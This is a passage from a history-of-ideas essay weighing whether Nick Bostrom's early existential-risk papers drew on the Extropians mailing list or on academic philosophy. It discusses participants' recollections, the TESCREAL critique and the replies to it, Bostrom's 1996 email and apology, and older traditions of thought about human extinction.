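| Hanson | Pasadena, then Berkeley | Caltech address in 1996, University of California office in 1998 |
| More | Los Angeles | Telephone number in 1998 |
| Finney | Probably Santa Barbara | Name of his internet host in 1998 |
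| Vinge | San Diego | Taught at San Diego State University |
| Sandberg | Stockholm | University address in 1996 |
| Leitl | Munich | University address in 2001 |
| Damien Broderick | Australia | Australian writer who took part in the Vinge discussion |

Calling the list Californian is partly accurate, since four of the eight were in California, but the messages place only Hanson in the Bay Area, and only for part of the period. Los Angeles, Pasadena and San Diego are in the south of the state, and the host name in Finney's messages (1998) points to Santa Barbara, roughly 300 miles from San Francisco. Hanson was still in Pasadena in 1996, when he and Bostrom debated the Great Filter and the policing of AIs, the ideas that Bostrom most clearly took from the list.

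Later events may have encouraged people to remember the list as a Bay Area one. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. He sent his notice to eight addresses the following year, including a list called "bafuture", apparently short for Bay Area futurists. If so, futurists in the region had a local list by then, separate from the successor to the Extropians list.

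## What participants recall and what later writers claim

Bostrom wrote his own history of the movement, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, in 2005, three years after *Existential Risks* appeared. He admitted that the quality of messages on the email lists had varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best conversations were in some respects far ahead of printed books and journals, even though he was publishing in philosophy journals at the time. He praised the lists in general but did not trace the idea of existential risk to them. He came closest to acknowledging a debt when he remarked that his work on evolutionary dystopias was related to Hanson's on competing uploads and races to colonize space.

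Bostrom put the 2002 paper in a section called "The academic frontier", along with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and the work of Leslie, Rees and Posner on threats to human survival. The section also covers Drexler and Yudkowsky, so he was using "academic" loosely. He opened the section by saying that academia had "picked up the ball" and started to analyse transhumanist questions, which implies that transhumanists had worked on them first.

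### Recollections from 2015

Ten years later, Khatchadourian (2015) gave a more personal account in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*. According to the profile, Bostrom came across an anthology of German philosophy in a Swedish library in 1989 and began to educate himself. As a graduate student in Stockholm, he studied the philosopher W. V. Quine under an adviser who wrote "not clear" all over his papers. In 1995 he wrote a poem about a general who oversleeps, gallops after his troops, hears a jet overhead and realizes that he is obsolete. He learned of the Extropians list only in 1996, while in London.

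If these dates are right, Bostrom was already thinking about machines making human virtues obsolete before he read the list. The poem is better evidence than a memory because he wrote it at the time, although Khatchadourian had to rely on Bostrom's summary of the Swedish. But the poem describes a general watching a jet, which is far from a theory of superintelligence.

Bostrom had little interest in conventional philosophy because he expected superintelligent minds to make it obsolete. He compared philosophers to people digging a subway line with small shovels the day before a bulldozer arrives. He suggested they might do more good by putting up a signpost so that the bulldozer starts in the right place. His doctoral work on the Doomsday argument baffled his advisers. They respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions, and they mostly left him alone.

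Bostrom probably did not get his views on extinction from his teachers. But academic philosophy could still have influenced him through books and journals, since he could read writers such as Leslie whether or not his advisers agreed with them.

Daniel Hill, a philosopher who befriended Bostrom when both were graduate students in London, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of a desire to live forever. Sandberg compared the list to the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. These remarks are about Bostrom's motives and the list's atmosphere, and they don't help date any particular idea.

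All these people were remembering events from long before, and most had a reason to remember them in a certain way.

| Account | Years after 1996 | The speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's history, 2005 | 9 | He had co-founded an association to make transhumanism academically respectable |
| Bostrom to Khatchadourian, 2015 | 19 | He directed an Oxford institute and had a best-selling book |
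| Sandberg to Khatchadourian, 2015 | 19 | He worked at Bostrom's institute |
| Hill to Khatchadourian, 2015 | 19 | He was a friend, with no obvious stake in who gets the credit |
| More in the Roots of Progress newsletter | Decades | He had co-founded the institute that ran the list |

The audience may also have mattered. In his history, Bostrom praised the list's more thoughtful regulars by name. In 2015 he told a general magazine that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of looking flaky. He was not contradicting himself, since his examples of cranks came from the popular media, science fiction and retired physicists. But each account suited its audience.

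### Did Bostrom put the list's ideas in order?

Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom became the leading transhumanist philosopher by bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem where they formed". His account of who did what is plausible. Subscribers to the list produced ideas quickly and checked them unevenly. Bostrom had the training to define terms, separate cases and state his assumptions, so he could turn a dispute about hostile machines into a publishable journal article. This account would also explain why several of the 2002 scenarios appeared on the list first, while the grid of scope and intensity apparently did not.

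Khatchadourian also explained why outsiders took up the subject. After repeated disappointments, AI researchers had turned to narrower problems such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if they succeeded began to seem silly. Years later Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who headed their professional association, organized a meeting in California that included a panel on long-term consequences. Most of the researchers were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and some worried that the transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency.

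But many of the ideas are older than the internet, as Khatchadourian recounts in his own history of AI. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some point. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doubted that a machine could be completely intelligent and completely obedient. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Horvitz had known Good and was surprised to see outsiders studying his paper like a Bible.

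Khatchadourian's account of the 1990s relies mainly on interviews with Bostrom and people who knew him. Such interviews are useful for learning how someone saw his own life, but they are poor evidence of who said something first. Khatchadourian also judged that Bostrom contributed rigour rather than deep originality, but he was writing about the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That judgement fits the earlier papers less well, because Bostrom was supplying arguments of his own on the list in 1996.

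Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, used the archive itself and was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk subscribers had already covered in 1996. This is good evidence that the debate is older than many people think, but not that the ideas were new in 1996, when Leslie published a book about many of the same dangers.

### Gebru and Torres on a single tradition

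The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that runaway machine intelligence will transform the world), cosmism (a plan to spread posthuman minds through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes the seven as a single entity that has existed since the late 1980s, with each new ideology shaped by the ones before.

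There is a strong case for continuity between transhumanism and later work on existential risk. Bostrom went from the Extropians list and the World Transhumanist Association to an institute at Oxford whose subject longtermists took up. Yudkowsky went from the same list to the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. The 2002 paper is evidence on its own, because it counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. A philosopher who wanted only to prevent extinction had no reason to define the term that way, so transhumanism shaped the paper's central concept as well as its examples.

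Torres's evidence consists mainly of published writings, public statements and links between people and organizations. These establish a shared outlook but not the origin of each argument. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList. Bostrom meets that test regardless of his sources, which for parts of the 2002 paper included Leslie.

Gebru and Torres also don't claim that the tradition began on the mailing list. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, their joint paper traces the thinking behind much of today's effort to build general AI to Anglo-American eugenics. Torres stresses the role of the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. If they are right, the Extropians inherited a good deal from British science, so their account gives little support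 to the claim that the tradition began in the Bay Area.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people in Silicon Valley share many assumptions without noticing them. Brennan adds that a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree too, since both think that citizens should vote and may criticize their rulers. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the TESCREAL ideas as if they accepted all of them. Someone can worry about advanced AI, for example, without wanting to become posthuman.

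Brennan also suggests that Torres's real complaint may be about analytic ethics, the branch of academic philosophy that tests moral principles with strange and often repugnant cases. If so, one of the most criticized habits of longtermists came from philosophy seminars. But Brennan's suggestion fits Bostrom's later work better than the early papers, because in 2002 he relied more on scenarios than on the kind of arithmetic he added in 2013.

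Both writers have a side in this dispute. Torres worked on existential risk, identified as a longtermist until about 2019, and deeply regrets it. That gives Torres inside knowledge and a strong reason to show the movement at its worst. Brennan writes with obvious sympathy for effective altruists.

### Safety as a way to make transhumanism respectable

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists won acceptance by talking less about utopia and more about safety. They admitted that their favourite technologies were dangerous, which protected them from criticism while they kept urging people to develop those technologies. She calls this "inoculation". Her evidence includes a 2002 document in which James Hughes urged transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone.

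Two facts support Gleiberman's theory. In 1998 Bostrom said openly that he wanted to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. *Existential Risks* warns about superintelligence but also recommends developing it faster, the combination her theory predicts.

But Bostrom was worried about the danger before he had much use for it as a strategy. In September 1996 he told the Extropians that a malicious AI could annihilate humanity. He was trying to convince other transhumanists, who did not need him to make transhumanism look respectable. Gleiberman could fairly reply that someone may sincerely believe an argument and later find it useful, but then her theory explains why the idea spread better than it explains where it came from.

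Gleiberman also explicitly connects the Extropians with the Bay Area. She writes that their politics came from "San Francisco bohemianism and Silicon Valley technolibertarianism", citing a 1996 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron on what they called the Californian ideology. But More was living in Los Angeles, and similar politics alone don't place the group in San Francisco, though her description of their political style may be fair.

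### The 1996 email

Torres also brought to light the message that has most damaged Bostrom's reputation. In a 1996 message to the Extropians list, Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He argued that such bluntness would put off people outside the list. He said that he did not dislike black people or want anyone to treat them badly, but that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur.

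In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding the email in 2022 and writing to everyone in the thread to check that it was real. One confirmed it. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently told Bostrom. In January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. He called his use of the slur repulsive, but said he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups.

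Torres and other critics thought Bostrom was more worried about publicity than sorry. They noted that he had apologized for the slur without clearly saying that the claim about intelligence was false, and Torres concluded that he probably still believed it. Sandberg replied that the email did not represent the man he had known for 25 years, and that cultural changes had made it more offensive than it was in 1996. Several people who had been students in the 1990s answered that it would have been just as shocking then. Oxford held an inquiry. According to an extract Bostrom later put on his website, the university said in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that it considered his apology sincere.

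Torres connects the email with the "dysgenic" passage in *Existential Risks*. The passage does not mention race, but Torres infers a racial meaning from Bostrom's remark that people with greater intellectual achievement had fewer children "in some places", since white people then tended to have lower fertility than other groups. A chapter that Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2017 is stronger evidence for this reading. It repeats the claim about IQ and fertility, and one of the papers it cites compares the test scores of black and white people. But the chapter came out fifteen years later, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what Bostrom meant in 2002.

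None of this shows that the "dysgenic" passage came from the list. In the email, Bostrom said his belief was based on what he had read. The email is better evidence about the list's culture, because he expected many subscribers to appreciate "unabashed objectivity". The worry about inherited intelligence was also much older than the list. Bostrom notes in his own history that in the early twentieth century, both racists and left-leaning progressives feared that modern society was damaging the gene pool. An idea is not respectable just because academics held it, since scientists at leading universities took part in that debate.

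### Histories that begin before the lists

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) trace transhumanism back to Britain after the First World War. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1924 that future parents would grow embryos outside the womb, and he later wrote that humanity might otherwise go extinct. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people living for a century or so in ordinary bodies and then exchanging them for machinery. Both were socialists. Bell and Taillandier write that the movement's centre later shifted from Britain to the United States, its politics moved from socialism to liberalism, and computing joined biology among its main hopes.

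Bell and Taillandier say that most scholars and transhumanists, including Bostrom in his 2005 history, describe the movement as a product of the years after 1945. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who wrote of a tradition that Haldane and Bernal had started. But they are right to look beyond the participants' own accounts. They used the archives of the Extropians list as well as published works, so their evidence is broader than Khatchadourian's or Torres's. They write about political ideas and do not try to trace the source of each argument in Bostrom's four papers.

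Their comparison of More and Bostrom does bear on those papers. They distinguish a libertarian transhumanism that rejects state sovereignty from one in which states and markets would govern technology worldwide. The first was More's, and the second is much closer to Bostrom's policy advice in *Existential Risks*. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly says that Bostrom contradicts More's core tenets.

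This disagreement came up on the list in October 1997, when a subscriber asked in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* whether someone could be an Extropian and still believe that only a world dictatorship would prevent a nanotechnological disaster. So we can't tell whether an idea came from the list just from whether it sounds Extropian or whether More would have rejected it.

Taillandier's other work is narrower. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she used mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards to study cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she includes the effort to reduce existential risk among the stories that transhumanists tell about the future, alongside revolution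 and gradual improvement. This supports the view that Bostrom's warnings came from within the transhumanist movement. But a study of transhumanist sources will naturally find the transhumanist side of an idea and may miss the side found in philosophy journals.

Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020) traces the idea of human extinction back further, to the Enlightenment. Moynihan distinguishes extinction from the end of the world that religious believers had long expected. An apocalypse fulfils a divine plan, while extinction might leave a universe in which nothing matters to anyone. He argues that people had to stop assuming that the universe was bound to contain minds and values before they could see extinction as a risk they might prevent. On this view, Bostrom joined a line of thought that was more than two hundred years old.

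Works from the decades just before Bostrom's papers make the argument for academic descent even stronger. Gleiberman mentions that in 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued it would be "temporally parochial" to count future generations for less than our own. She thinks his discussion sets out many of the main ideas of contemporary transhumanism. Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars dates from 1984, and Leslie's survey of the dangers from 1996. A philosophy student could have assembled most of the moral case for preventing extinction from these works alone.

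But Bostrom didn't necessarily use every idea that was available to him. His citations show that he drew on Leslie, while his best-known use of Parfit's comparison dates from 2013. In 2005 he credited Parfit with clarifying moral questions that arise for transhumanists, but didn't say that Parfit had raised them. Moynihan's Enlightenment thinkers, who are more distant still, help explain why people in the 1990s could think about extinction at all, but not why Bostrom's list includes an upload who takes over the world.

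Some of these historians also had links to Bostrom. Moynihan worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, as did Elise Bohan, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the history of transhumanism. They had more reason than most to see the institute's subject as part of a long and serious tradition, though this doesn't make their work wrong. On the other side, Gleiberman thanked Taillandier for comments on her paper, so their accounts are not entirely independent.

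### What counts as an origin

Much of the disagreement comes from using "origin" in different senses. An entry on the website Critical Posthumanism says that modern transhumanism began with the Extropians around 1990, but also that their ideas had a much longer history. Both statements can be true, because a movement can begin long after the ideas it adopts.

The origin we give for the feedback loop in AI development depends on whether we are asking who first stated the idea or where Bostrom first had to defend its consequences against a determined critic. Good described it in print in 1965, though someone may have stated it earlier, and Vinge made it famous in 1993. Clemmensen and Bostrom argued about it on the Extropians list in 1996, and Bostrom used it in a paper the following year. The list is our best answer for where he first had to defend it, but we can't tell from this where he first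 came across the idea.

People also disagree about how separate the lists and the universities were. Khatchadourian wrote that AI scientists and transhumanists "could not have been more different". That may be right about AI scientists, but it is less true of philosophers and economists. Hanson was a list regular who also held a university post, and Bostrom discussed Leslie's book on the list while writing a thesis on the Doomsday argument. Khatchadourian himself noted that the line between Bostrom's academic work and his activism had blurred.

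If the same people moved in both circles, some ideas, such as those in Hanson's essay on the Great Filter, can't be attributed to only one of them. Bell and Taillandier credit philosophers at leading universities, above all Oxford, with helping to make transhumanism credible. The philosophers' influence explains much about its later reputation, but Bostrom wrote all four papers before he went to Oxford.

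### Whether the origin matters

An argument's strange origins don't make it weaker. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the debate about AI was really about religion and that people were using metaphysics to cope with the human condition. Hill's remark about wanting to live forever could support a similar view of Bostrom. But someone who wants to live forever has a good reason to find out what might kill him, and he may be right about it. A critic who wants to show that a superintelligence would not turn the solar system into a calculator has to find a mistake in the reasoning.

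Critics can do this without knowing anything about the lists. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition is so demanding that vast historical violence counts as a lesser kind of risk. That objection has the same force wherever he wrote the definition. Brennan makes a related point about AI, arguing that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is over facts, and that people who think AI may cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of transhumanism. This goes a little too far, because values also affect how much we should give up to reduce a small risk, but facts settle much of the question.

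The origin matters more when we rely on agreement. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each independent expert who accepts it doubles them. Five experts would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If four of them learned the claim from the fifth, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or about 67%. Three of the five people Bostrom thanked by name in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" were regulars in the same circle, so their approval would count for less than approval from people who had reached similar conclusions separately. Hanson is an exception, because he belonged to the circle and still argued against rapid takeover.

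Knowing where ideas came from can also help us find what their author missed. The audience for Bostrom's talk in Palo Alto was unlikely to challenge him for ranking nanotechnology first. The ranking may still be right, but this gives us a reason to check the evidence for it ourselves.
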